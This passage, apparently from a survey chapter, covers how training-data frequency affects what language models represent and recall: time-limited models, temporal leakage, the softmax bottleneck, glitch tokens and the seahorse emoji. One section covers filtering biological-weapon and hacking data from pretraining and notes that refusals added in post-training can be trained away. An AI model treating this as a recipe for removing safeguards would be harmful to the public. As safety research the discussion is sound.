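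### Frequency and linear representations of facts

Researchers have a known list of features for small networks, but in a real model they have to choose what to look for. Factual relations are convenient because each has many examples. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examines how the frequency of facts in the training text affects how a model represents them.

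They used a method called linear relational embeddings. Given "Miles Davis plays the", a model passes the hidden state for "Miles Davis" through many further layers before it predicts "trumpet". The method tries to replace all these layers with a single linear formula:

$$o \approx A s + c$$

Here $s$ is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, and $o$ is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the object. To find the matrix $A$ and the vector $c$, Merullo and colleagues measured how the final state responds to small changes in the subject's state for eight musicians, and averaged the results. They then tested whether the same formula worked for other musicians.

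The main test, called causality, uses the formula to edit a subject's hidden state so that the model should give a different answer, such as that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The causality score is the share of edits that succeed. A score near 100% means that one simple map accounts for nearly the whole relation.

Merullo and colleagues studied 25 factual relations, such as countries and their capitals, but dropped one from the analysis because most of its answers were "Antarctica". For two versions of OLMo, a model with public training data, they reconstructed the sequences of text used in training and counted how often each subject and object had appeared in the same sequence by each of eight points in training, from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens. For a third model, GPT-J, they used counts from its complete training text.

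Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often subjects and objects appeared together. The correlations with the frequency of subjects alone and objects alone were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. Causality was consistently above 90% once the average number of co-occurrences in a relation passed a threshold:

| Model | Weights | Average co-occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | about 1,000 |
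| GPT-J | 6 billion | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | about 4,000 |

It didn't matter whether a relation reached the threshold early or late in training. The smallest model needed the most examples, as we'd expect if its representations interfere more with each other, but three models are too few to establish a trend. The thresholds apply to whole relations, so they don't imply that a model needs 1,000 mentions to learn one fact. Some relations below the threshold also had good linear representations. Because Merullo and colleagues did not change the training text, the correlation could partly reflect other differences, such as common relations being simpler.

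The relation between stars and their constellations is an exception. When shown five solved examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average. But causality was 44%. So a model can answer correctly without having a linear representation of the relation, at least of the kind this method finds. It may use a nonlinear procedure, or separate maps for different stars. Foods and their countries of origin showed the opposite pattern partway through training, when causality was 65% but accuracy was only 42%. By the end of training the two measures were usually close.

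Merullo and colleagues also used a model's representation of a term to estimate how often the term occurred in the training text. This could be useful for models whose weights are public but whose training text is secret. They trained a regression on the causality scores and similar measures from one model and applied it to another. On GPT-J, its estimate of an object's frequency was within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% for a regression that used only the model's answers and probabilities, and 31% for always guessing the average. On OLMo the advantage was smaller, at 49% versus 41% for both alternatives.

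The regression's individual estimates can be far off. It estimated 845,000 occurrences for "Portuguese", which actually occurred 561,000 times, and 975,000 for the constellation Boötes, which occurred 2,817 times. Princess Diana occurred 27,094 times, but the regression estimated 5,826 when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry. The regression is a rough guide to well-represented terms and could badly mislead anyone looking for gaps in a model's training text. A concept's frequency also affects how large a dictionary of features must be before the concept appears in it.

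### How rarity affects recall

Researchers linked rare facts to wrong answers well before they looked for the cause inside models. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy on a question correlated strongly with the number of training documents that mentioned the relevant entity. In the same year, Mallen and colleagues found that models of the time were reliable only for popular entities. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) found a similar pattern for vocabulary, with small models scoring much lower on rare words than on common ones. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words improved their handling of rare words without any increase in model size, so the small models had the capacity to do better but lacked exposure.

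Current models are much larger, but rarity still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten academic references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. For 16 models of known size, this formula fitted the results:

$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

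$P$ is the model's size in billions of weights, and $S$ is the number of academic works on the topic, used as a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training text. For a model with 70 billion weights, the formula predicts a score of 0.57 on a topic with a million works and 0.18 on one with a hundred. It also implies that a model would need to be about twice as large to recall a topic just as well if the topic were ten times rarer.

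The smallest models mostly repeated a few familiar names. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Larger models recalled more obscure work. The median paper correctly recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, still scored only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works, compared with 0.90 on climate change.

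Smith and colleagues explain their formula through superposition. Frequent mentions strengthen a fact's signal, and a larger network has less interference. This explanation fits Liu and colleagues' results from small networks, but the formula explains only 60% of the variation in scores, and other theories could predict a similar curve. Smith and colleagues also had no access to the models' training text, so they could not count mentions directly.

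A low score on this test could mean that a model never stored a reference or that it couldn't retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues measured storage and recall separately for facts from Wikipedia, comparing the least-viewed fifth of pages with the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed. The gap in recall was much wider. Without reasoning first, the model could answer questions about only 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, compared with 84.6% from the most-viewed. Reasoning added 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones.

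Storage is still a bigger problem than recall in small models. Gemma 3 failed to store 85% of the facts with 1 billion weights and 23% with 27 billion. The largest models still make errors on rare facts, as was found in 2023, but when facts are as well documented as those on Wikipedia, these models now mainly have trouble recalling them.

None of these comparisons controlled how often a model saw a fact. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, controlled it by inventing 2,048 facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They wrote many paraphrases of each fact and mixed them into the training text at set rates. On multiple-choice questions, models did no better than chance on facts they had never seen, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so each further gain takes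 several times as many mentions. This is good evidence that frequency itself causes better recall.

Gaber and colleagues found that when models were trained on two languages, seeing a fact in one did little to help them answer questions about it in the other. In a small model trained on English and Arabic, seeing a fact in the other language was worth only 0.9% as much as seeing it in the language of the question. For a model with 7 billion weights, the figure was 5.9%. To find out why, they trained models on two copies of English that were identical except that each had its own set of tokens. Again, almost nothing carried over, but when the two versions of each token shared half of their initial vector, seeing a fact in the other copy was worth 83% as much as seeing it in the copy used for the question.

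A fact's total frequency in the training text can therefore be a misleading guide to how well a model recalls it in a given language. A model trained on a thousand Arabic mentions of a local politician might recall almost nothing about that politician in English. Translating the Arabic training text word by word into English tokens made an exposure in the other language worth more, but still at most 12.6% as much as one in the same language.

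## What happens when a subject is missing from the training text

The rarest subjects are those the training text never mentions. They are hard to study in ordinary chatbots, because nobody can be sure that trillions of words of web text contain nothing on a given topic. Models trained only on text from before a chosen date are much better for this, because researchers know in advance that anything that first appeared after that date should be missing.

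### Models trained only on old text

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie in April 2026 with a post called *Introducing talkie*. The model has 13 billion weights and was the largest of this kind they knew of. They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. For comparison, they trained a second model with the same design and the same amount of computation on modern web pages.

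Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge. Removing the knowledge questions about things nobody could have known in 1930 roughly halved the gap.

Levine and colleagues suspect that the other half comes from the mix of subjects in old publications and the quality of the text, since the software that converts scanned pages into words makes many mistakes. In their experiments, models trained on this software's raw output reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised the figure to about 70%. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, point out that every available model differs from a time-limited one in more than its cutoff. This is also true of talkie's twin, which was trained on web pages instead of the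 patents and court reports used to train talkie.

A model's score also depends on the style of the test questions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. One of their tests asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing questions on modern topics barely changed TypewriterLM's score. But rewriting some of the remaining questions in the prose of the 1800s raised its accuracy from 36% to 40% and lowered that of Qwen3-4B, a modern model, from 66% to 54%. Part of what looks like missing knowledge in a model trained only on old text is therefore unfamiliarity with modern English.

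Surprisal shows the gap more directly, because the model doesn't have to answer questions. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated talkie's surprisal per byte of text. It rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues did the same with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The surprisal of the time-limited models began to rise around their cutoff dates, while that of Llama 3.1 8B, trained on modern text, stayed roughly flat.

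New words account for some of this. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained models on Polish text published up to 1918 and placed older and newer words in matched sentences. For the largest model, the newer words had about 3.1 bits more surprisal per byte. Each bit halves the probability, so a byte of a newer word was typically eight to nine times less probable than a byte of an older one. Modern Polish models showed no such gap.

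### Building an unfamiliar concept from examples

Text from before 1931 contains no mention of programming languages or digital computers, so a Python test measures how well a model trained only on that text can handle a concept missing from it. Levine and colleagues compared these models with modern ones, in pairs of increasing scale. They put a few example functions in the prompt and gave each model 100 attempts at each problem. The models trained on pre-1931 text solved far fewer problems, though they slowly improved with scale.

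All the correct programs were either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write the decoder. The model copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues take this as a hint that the model understands inverse functions. It may well, since old arithmetic books explain that subtraction undoes addition, but with 100 attempts a one-character change could also be luck.

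Without examples, talkie made something up. In a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) asked it for a pelican riding a bicycle as an SVG, a modern image format. Talkie replied that such an SVG "was generated in 1860" and described the bird perched on the saddle. It evidently treated the unknown abbreviation as some sort of picture, a sensible guess, and invented a date and a backstory. Nothing in the reply would warn a reader that the model had never seen the term.

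### Relative surprisal and the missing cutoff year

A model's surprisal can rise after its cutoff because it lacks knowledge of later events, but accounts of those events might also just be harder to predict, for instance because they contain more unusual names. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) accounts for this by dividing a model's surprisal by that of a modern model on the same text. Lüshi-1840 has 983 million weights, and its training text is classical Chinese meant to predate 1840.

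Such a text was hard to get because the available collections list only titles and, at best, a dynasty. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty name in its opening lines. This placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained twentieth-century material but almost nothing from the two centuries before 1840. When Liu gave a model trained on this corpus the Qing dynasty's reign names up to the one current in 1840, the model's top prediction was the start of the next name, from a reign that began in 1851.

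For the second attempt, Liu had a modern language model classify most of the books from their titles, categories and opening characters. Automatic rules then deleted paragraphs containing names that revealed a later date. This left 12,262 books with 1.28 billion characters. In the reign-name test, the start of the 1851 name dropped to 203rd place.

To measure the gap, Liu used the annals in *Qingshi gao*, a history compiled between 1914 and 1927 that goes year by year from 1645 to 1911. Let $h_M(S)$ be the average surprisal per character of model $M$ on a set of paragraphs $S$, and let $R$ be a modern reference model, here Qwen2.5-7B. The relative surprisal is

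$$r_M(S) = \frac{h_M(S)}{h_R(S)}$$

and the statistic of interest compares late events with early ones:

$$\text{post/pre ratio} = \frac{r_M(\text{events after 1840})}{r_M(\text{events up to 1820})}$$

For events up to 1820, Lüshi-1840's surprisal was 0.958 times the reference model's, so the small specialised model predicted the text slightly better than a much larger general one. For events after 1840, its surprisal was 1.326 times the reference model's. This gives a post/pre ratio of 1.38 (95% interval 1.33 to 1.44). Four other modern models had ratios between 0.99 and 1.01.

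If the model had a sharp cutoff, relative surprisal would jump at 1840. It climbed gradually instead, starting some twenty years earlier, as the share of the test text's six-character sequences that also occur in the training text went down:

| Events | Relative surprisal | Sequences found in training text |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1820 | 0.96 | 17% |
| 1820s | 1.04 | 13% |
| 1830s | 1.10 | 10% |
| 1840s | 1.20 | 9% |
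| 1850s | 1.31 | 2–4% |

Training text can contain little about events shortly before its cutoff because people write history after the fact. The court chronicles that make up much of the training text for this period end in 1820, because officials didn't compile those of the next reign until 1856. An event of 1830 happened before the cutoff, but most of what was written about it came later. The same lag should make the cutoff less sharp for any time-limited model, and for ordinary chatbots, whose training text contains relatively little about the last months before their cutoff.

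Liu then trained three smaller models, with 294 million weights each, to check that the training text was responsible. One used only text up to 1644, and another used the 1840 corpus. The third used the 1840 corpus plus 34.3 million characters of later court records and books, which made the corpus 2.7% larger. This addition lowered the post/pre ratio from 1.33 to 1.16.

The comparison between the second and third models is even more convincing because it doesn't rely on a modern reference model. Their surprisals were within 2% of each other in every decade up to the 1810s. From the 1820s, where the added records begin, the model without them had 7% higher surprisal, and from the 1840s the difference was 10–20%. So the added text lowered surprisal for the decades it covered and had almost no effect on the others. About half of the original rise remained, perhaps because the additions cover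 the late period more thinly than the chronicles cover the earlier one, or because the reference model predicts text about late Qing events especially well. Liu could not separate these two explanations.

The model trained on text up to 1644 had a post/pre ratio of only 1.09, although its training text covered neither period. Its surprisal was already high on the earlier events, so there was less room for a rise. Another model, trained first on modern Chinese and then on an eighteenth-century imperial library, produced a curve shaped much like Lüshi-1840's. Relative surprisal can show that a model's training text covers one period less than another, but the curve is not a reliable way to tell when an unknown model's training text ends.

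### Later text that slips in

Liu also searched the cleaned corpus for later text, using signs that the cleaning rules had not used, and found at least four books probably written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model would have revealed this later text. This problem, called temporal leakage, affects every time-limited model that anyone has examined closely.

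An early version of talkie with 7 billion weights could identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal legislation. The version with 13 billion weights can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a classifier that detects anachronistic phrases, but misdated modern documents, or old books with modern introductions and footnotes, can get past such a filter.

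Luo and colleagues traced two leaks in TypewriterLM, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first volume. Later volumes of series that began before 1913 therefore entered the training text. Searching for modern words also produces false positives. Kocur found that Stalin was a surname in the Polish press of 1914, and that a loan agreement from 1908 included the year 1968 because the last payment was due then.

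Asking a model about events after its cutoff is a good check for leaks of later text only if the model is good at recalling what it has read. Luo and colleagues asked several time-limited models about 1,744 events and required the right year plus some other correct information. The chat version of talkie did this for 34.5% of the events before its cutoff and none of the 1,025 after it, even though its developers had found leaks. TypewriterLM's best score was 6.2% before the cutoff and 0.1% after. A model that can't recall 94% of the events it should have read about would probably fail to recall most leaked ones too, so its low score on later events is weak evidence that nothing leaked.

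Post-training can introduce modern expectations even if the pretraining text contains no modern writing. Levine and colleagues used Claude, a modern chatbot, to rate talkie's responses during this stage, and one version of talkie ended up writing listicles. To avoid this, Luo and colleagues limited TypewriterLM's training responses to words from a passage published before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this".

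### Why telling a modern model to forget is different

Telling a modern chatbot to ignore everything after a certain date would be far cheaper than training a model only on text from before that date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested such instructions on three models from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o kept to the cutoff on 65% of simple factual questions and 51% of questions about what would happen next, where a later event that the question doesn't mention affects the answer.

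Suppose a user sets a model's knowledge cutoff at 1913 and asks whether a Russian railway bond is a safe investment for the next ten years. The model can easily avoid mentioning the 1917 revolution, but keeping it from influencing the answer is much harder. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its success on such questions to 25%, possibly because the reasoning brought up later facts. Having it first restate the cutoff and recall relevant facts from before that date raised the figure to 66%.

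Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 whether 900 historical events had ever occurred, with the knowledge cutoff set at or before each event, so the correct answer was always "no". With a plain instruction, the model got 67% right when the cutoff was the year of the event and 75% when it was nine years earlier. The best prompt raised both scores to around 90%.

Better prompts or newer models might well bring that close to 100%, but this would not create a gap in the model's knowledge. To answer "no" for the right reason, the instructed model has to recognise the event and place it after the cutoff. A time-limited model answers "no", or makes something up, because its training text doesn't contain the event. The instruction changes a modern model's answers, but the later knowledge stays in its weights and can affect any probability it assigns.

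### Removing a subject on purpose

Developers can also leave out a subject because it is dangerous. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Post-training can teach such a model to refuse certain requests, but users can undo that with a little more training. If the model never learned the subject, they have to teach it from scratch.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by filtering documents relevant to biological weapons out of the pretraining text and training models on what was left. These models resisted retraining on the subject much better than models whose safeguards were added after pretraining, and they were not noticeably worse at other things. But they could still use dangerous information when the prompt contained it. A document from a search engine can partly fill a gap left by pretraining, as the Python examples in talkie's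 prompt did.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI similarly left attack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. In the company's test, which requires a model to exploit real software flaws, a version trained with the attack material solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version kept about five-sixths of the other version's improvement over Kimi K3.

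In December the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the released model was about as good as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, at attacking three simulated computer networks. The removal therefore did not leave a blind spot.

One reason is that the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so the company did not repeat the original pretraining. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot removed security material from mid-training, which comes between pretraining and post-training, and from reinforcement learning. The model therefore kept anything Kimi K3 had learned about hacking from its pretraining text. The comparison measures how much the later material added, but it doesn't show what would happen if a developer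 filtered everything from the beginning.

The test also gave the model a lot of information. Maier notes that the model received the program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It had to work out an attack on that code, and remembering earlier attacks was only one way to do so.

### When a model can rebuild what was removed

Even complete filtering might not have removed the ability to hack, because hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming skills. Someone who understands how a program manages memory, and can read code closely enough to fix its bugs, already has most of the skills needed to exploit a program. Moonshot deliberately kept general coding tasks in the training. A model that practises on programming problems through reinforcement learning may also discover useful tricks it never read about.

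When a subject is removed from the training text, a model can still get right only what follows from patterns it can learn elsewhere. Misra and Mahowald's models are a small-scale example. They often got "a beautiful five days" right without having seen the construction.

Arbitrary facts are different, because a model can't infer them from related text. It could not work out the details of a law that Congress passed in 1935 from any amount of political reporting from the 1920s. Liu's other test of Lüshi-1840 used facts that can be partly inferred. Educated Chinese men traditionally had a courtesy name, which was often related in meaning to their given name. When Liu had the model choose among four courtesy names, it was right for 82% of people who had died before 1800 and 35% of those born in 1840 or later, where guessing would give 25%. The meanings of the names may have helped the model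 a little with people it had never read about, but most of the information it needed was missing from its training text. Qwen2.5-7B scored 73% and 66% for the same two groups.

A model can also rebuild part of a concept and miss the rest. Liu asked Lüshi-1840 to continue a sentence about the "fire-wheel carriage", a nineteenth-century Chinese word for the train. The model wrote that the carriage got its name from the force of fire. That's a good reading of the word, but it doesn't mention rails, steam or passengers, which the model would have had to learn from somebody who had seen a train.

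Filtering may look more effective in *Deep Ignorance* than in Kimi K3.1 Pro because dangerous biology probably depends more on specific facts that a model can't deduce, while hacking depends more on general skill. The two cases also differ in model size and the stage of filtering, so the comparison is only suggestive. A proper test for hacking would involve pretraining a large model several times, first without the attack material and then also without increasing amounts of related programming text. Removing enough text would presumably eliminate the model's ability to hack, but it might also leave the model of little use for programming.

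## Concepts a model represents but cannot readily express

A language model answers only in tokens, so a concept in its hidden states must pass through the output layer to appear in an answer. That layer limits which probability distributions over tokens the model can produce, and some concepts have no token of their own. Even when neither limit matters, a model may state a fact in reply to one question but not another.

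### What a narrow output layer rules out

Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Put the hidden states for many contexts into a matrix $H$, one per row, and the output layer's token vectors into a matrix $W$. The scores for all contexts are then

$$L = HW^{\top}, \qquad \mathrm{rank}(L) \le D$$

where $D$ is the length of a hidden state. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build its rows, so every row of 128,000 scores is a mixture of the same 4,096 patterns. Turning scores into log-probabilities subtracts one constant from each row, which can raise the rank by at most one. In 2018 Yang and colleagues pointed out that if the true log-probabilities have a higher rank than that, no model of this width can match them exactly, however good its other layers are. This limit is called the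 softmax bottleneck.

The effect is drastic in a model with a one-dimensional hidden state $h$ and three tokens whose vectors are −1, 0.2 and 1. The tokens' scores are $-h$, $0.2h$ and $h$. The third token scores highest when $h$ is positive, the first scores highest when $h$ is negative, and all three tie when $h$ is zero, so the middle token never scores highest alone. Its probability peaks at 34%, when $h$ is about 0.2 and the third token has 40%. The model could not learn to predict the middle token with confidence, even if that token always followed a particular context.

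The middle token's vector, 0.2, equals 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 1, so its score is always the same weighted average of the other two tokens' scores and can't exceed the higher one. The same limit applies at any width to a token whose vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors.

A second dimension removes this problem. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that with two or more dimensions, suitable weights can give the most likely next token in any context almost exactly its true probability, whatever the vocabulary size. For example, suppose the tokens are placed around a unit circle. A hidden state that points at a token gives it the highest score, and lengthening the hidden state raises that token's probability towards 1. But with 1,000 tokens on the circle, the hidden state would need a length of about 233,000 to make a token 100 times as likely as its neighbour.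 Training may never reach such weights, even though they exist in theory.

Getting several likely tokens right at once is harder. Chang and McCallum showed in 2022 that a single hidden state can't be close to every plausible next word. Suppose the vectors for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form a parallelogram, so that king + woman = queen + man. The scores then obey the same equation, and therefore

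$$p(\text{king})\,p(\text{woman}) = p(\text{queen})\,p(\text{man})$$

After a sentence about whether to bow first to the king or the woman, the sensible prediction is about 50% for each. A model cannot make this prediction if its word vectors exactly satisfy king + woman = queen + man. When "king" and "woman" are equally likely, "queen" and "man" must together get at least as much probability as they do, so neither "king" nor "woman" can get more than 25%. Real word vectors satisfy the equation only approximately, and their thousands of dimensions leave plenty of room to deviate from it.

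The limit seems to matter rarely in practice. In 2022, Grivas and colleagues searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that could never be the model's top prediction. Only 13 models had any, and those tokens were rare.

Izzo tested the bottleneck more generally, on the same sample of contexts from the Pile that he had used to compare Pythia's predictions with the counts. He discarded the network and kept only the rank limit of 2,560, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights. He gave each context a freely adjustable hidden state and trained these states, together with a free set of token vectors, to match the counts. The resulting predictions were much closer to the counts than those of even the largest Pythia model. An output layer of this width can therefore represent the counts, but the trained models don't use its full capacity.

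This test favors the low-rank approximation, since every context has 2,560 numbers of its own and many contexts in the sample have only one or two continuations. Izzo also notes that the test covers about 84,000 contexts, whereas Pythia made some 300 billion predictions during training. A matrix with a row for each prediction might not compress as well.

### How the output layer weakens the training signal

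Godey and Artzi think the main harm occurs during training. After each prediction, the training procedure works out an error for every token, the predicted probability $p$ minus the observed share $q$. The rest of the network never receives this full list. It receives

$$\nabla_h = W^{\top}(p - q)$$

which has only $D$ numbers. Any part of the error at right angles to all $D$ columns of $W$ disappears.

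The three-token example shows how much of the error can be lost. Suppose $h$ is 0, so each token has probability 1/3, and the middle token is the right answer. The errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3, which form a vector of length 0.82. When each error is multiplied by its token's vector and the results are added, the first and third cancel, leaving −0.13. This corresponds to a component of length 0.09, or 11% of the length of the original error. The lost component is 99% as long as the original.

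Those two percentages don't add up to 100 because the components are perpendicular, so their squares add up instead. The same arithmetic applies to Godey and Artzi's main measurement. Across five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, they found that the part of the error removed by the output layer is 95–99% as long as the original, which leaves a part roughly 14–31% as long. For a model with the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, a random choice of 4,096 directions would preserve about 18% of the length. The output layer therefore seems to do little better than a random choice, although Godey and Artzi calculate that a fairly small number of well-chosen directions could capture 50–70% of the signal.

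To test whether a lower-rank output layer slows learning, eight models with the same 2-billion-weight design were trained with the layer's rank restricted to values from 32 to 4,096. The model with the highest rank needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the lowest-rank model reached after about 11 billion. Even the last doubling, from 2,048 to 4,096, improved the average test score by 0.55 points. But a lower rank also restricts which probabilities a model can express, so this experiment can't separate that effect from slower learning.

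To test whether a model can fail to learn something it is able to represent, Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is a single repeated symbol. A transformer can represent this language perfectly with two dimensions, and theirs had 576, so any failure must come from training. The model learned to repeat the symbol when the vocabulary had 16,384 symbols, made mistakes with 32,768, and with 131,072 did not learn properly at any learning rate they tried. However, the amount of training text was the same each time, so the model was trained on each symbol about 2,500 times with the smallest vocabulary and 300 times with the largest. Some of the failure could come from having fewer examples of each symbol.

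The remedies they tried, such as a penalty for misaligned updates, all made training slower. They had more success with a second route from the network to the prediction. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, add a component that points to an earlier position in the text and proposes the token found there. The final probability of a token $v$ is

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda\,p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

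where the model sets $\lambda$ afresh for each prediction. Copying is often useful, because about 60% of the tokens in a popular collection of web text have already occurred within the preceding 4,000 or so. At 1.7 billion weights, a model with the new component reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times faster, and its average score on standard tests rose from 62.5% to 63.1%.

The model also got better at predicting tokens that it didn't copy. We would expect this if the new component carried a clearer training signal back into the network. The rest of the network may also have had less copying to do, since these models used fewer of the internal circuits that normally do it. The gain at this size is modest. A wider channel for the training signal would make learning more efficient, but it wouldn't necessarily give a finished model any concept that it now lacks.

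### Tokens that training barely touched

The vocabulary causes a more visible kind of failure. Developers usually set the vocabulary before training, using a program that starts from single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. If they run this program on text that differs from the model's training text, some tokens may hardly ever occur in training.

The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", the name of a Reddit user who posted very often in a counting forum. The name had its own token in the vocabulary of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In 2023 Rumbelow and Watkins found that a version of GPT-3, when told to repeat the name, answered "distribute". Researchers call such tokens glitch tokens.

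The training rule explains what goes wrong. For a token $v$, the gradient of the loss with respect to its vector in the output layer is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ really came next and 0 otherwise. If $v$ never comes next, every training step pushes its vector away from the current hidden state. All unused tokens get nearly the same series of pushes, so they drift in the same direction and end up close together. A token's input vector, which the model looks up when it reads the token, gets no push at all if the token never occurs. It keeps its random starting value or, with weight decay, shrinks towards zero.

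In *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), Land and Bartolo used these traces to search for under-trained tokens. They looked for output vectors close to those of tokens known to be unused, or for unusually short input vectors, depending on the model's design. Then they prompted the model to repeat each candidate token. They found such tokens in a wide range of models.

The repetition test also works on its own. Willison's *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* describes how Henry applied it in 2025 to the 128,000 tokens of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, instructing them to repeat a string and write nothing else. When given " Nameeee", with a leading space, the models sometimes produced emoji and sometimes a mathematical expression.

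A model may still represent a concept whose name is a glitch token. If the name is misspelled or written with spaces between its parts, the tokenizer splits it into other tokens, which the model may have seen millions of times. Most concepts have no token of their own, and a model expresses them with several. The problem is more serious when no sequence of tokens can express the concept.

### The seahorse emoji

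There is no seahorse emoji. According to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* (2025), a user on X posted an exchange on September 6, 2025, in which ChatGPT did not recognize this. The benchmark, a hobby project, then tested other models. When asked to show the emoji, chatbots produced a fish or a horse, corrected themselves, produced something else, and sometimes continued like this for many lines.

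The AI researcher Theia Vogel proposed an explanation for the behaviour in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025), using the logit lens, which applies the output layer to hidden states from earlier layers.

First, the model treats the emoji as real. This is a reasonable guess. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel points out that many people wrongly remember one, and that Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, has plenty of other sea creatures. A proposal for a seahorse was rejected in 2018. (There was one in an early set outside Unicode, according to bubbles.town's *Long time no sea*.)

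The late layers build a hidden state that combines "seahorse" with "emoji". The same process works for a fish emoji, whose tokens have vectors that match the combination of "fish" and "emoji". Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation that when there is no match, the output layer still takes its dot products and the closest existing token comes out.

For example, suppose a hidden state has two dimensions, one for "seahorse" and one for "emoji", and its value is (1, 1). A token for the tropical fish emoji at (0.6, 1) scores 1.6, one for the horse emoji at (0.5, 1) scores 1.5, and the plain word "seahorse" at (1, 0) scores 1.0. A seahorse emoji at (1, 1) would have the highest score, 2.0. Because the vocabulary has no such token, softmax divides all the probability among the others, and the fish emoji gets the largest share.

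In real models an emoji is often several tokens long, which makes it harder for the model to abandon one it has started. Computers store the tropical fish and the horse face as four bytes each, and the first three are the same. Once a model has produced those three, any valid fourth byte will show the user an existing emoji, nearly always an animal.

The program then adds the wrong emoji to the text and runs the model again, so the input now contains a fish where a seahorse should be. The model can detect the mismatch and write a correction, but if it still represents the seahorse emoji as real, it outputs another wrong emoji.

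The seahorse emoji error has two causes. The model falsely believes the emoji exists, so it tries to produce one, and because there is no token for it, a fish appears instead. *The Model Has No Seahorse* (Spicker, 2026) argues that this differs from an ordinary false statement because the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output channel falls short, which would mean that more facts in the training data would not help. But the same models also answered "yes" when asked whether the emoji exists, a factual error that does not depend on the missing token. A model that had learned the right answer could write "there isn't one."

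Later models have been inconsistent. In a discussion among chatbots run by the company Opper, Kimi K2.5 claimed that Unicode approved a seahorse emoji in September 2022, and GPT-5 claimed that one was available on major platforms, but Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered that Unicode has none. The wording of the request also matters. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models had to choose whether to "present the seahorse emoji", and all six voted to do so, although Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonar Pro noted that it didn't exist. Kimi K2.5 presented a squid. These are single conversations with models that already have successors, so they show only that the error persisted after attention to it had faded.

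### Facts that come out in one direction

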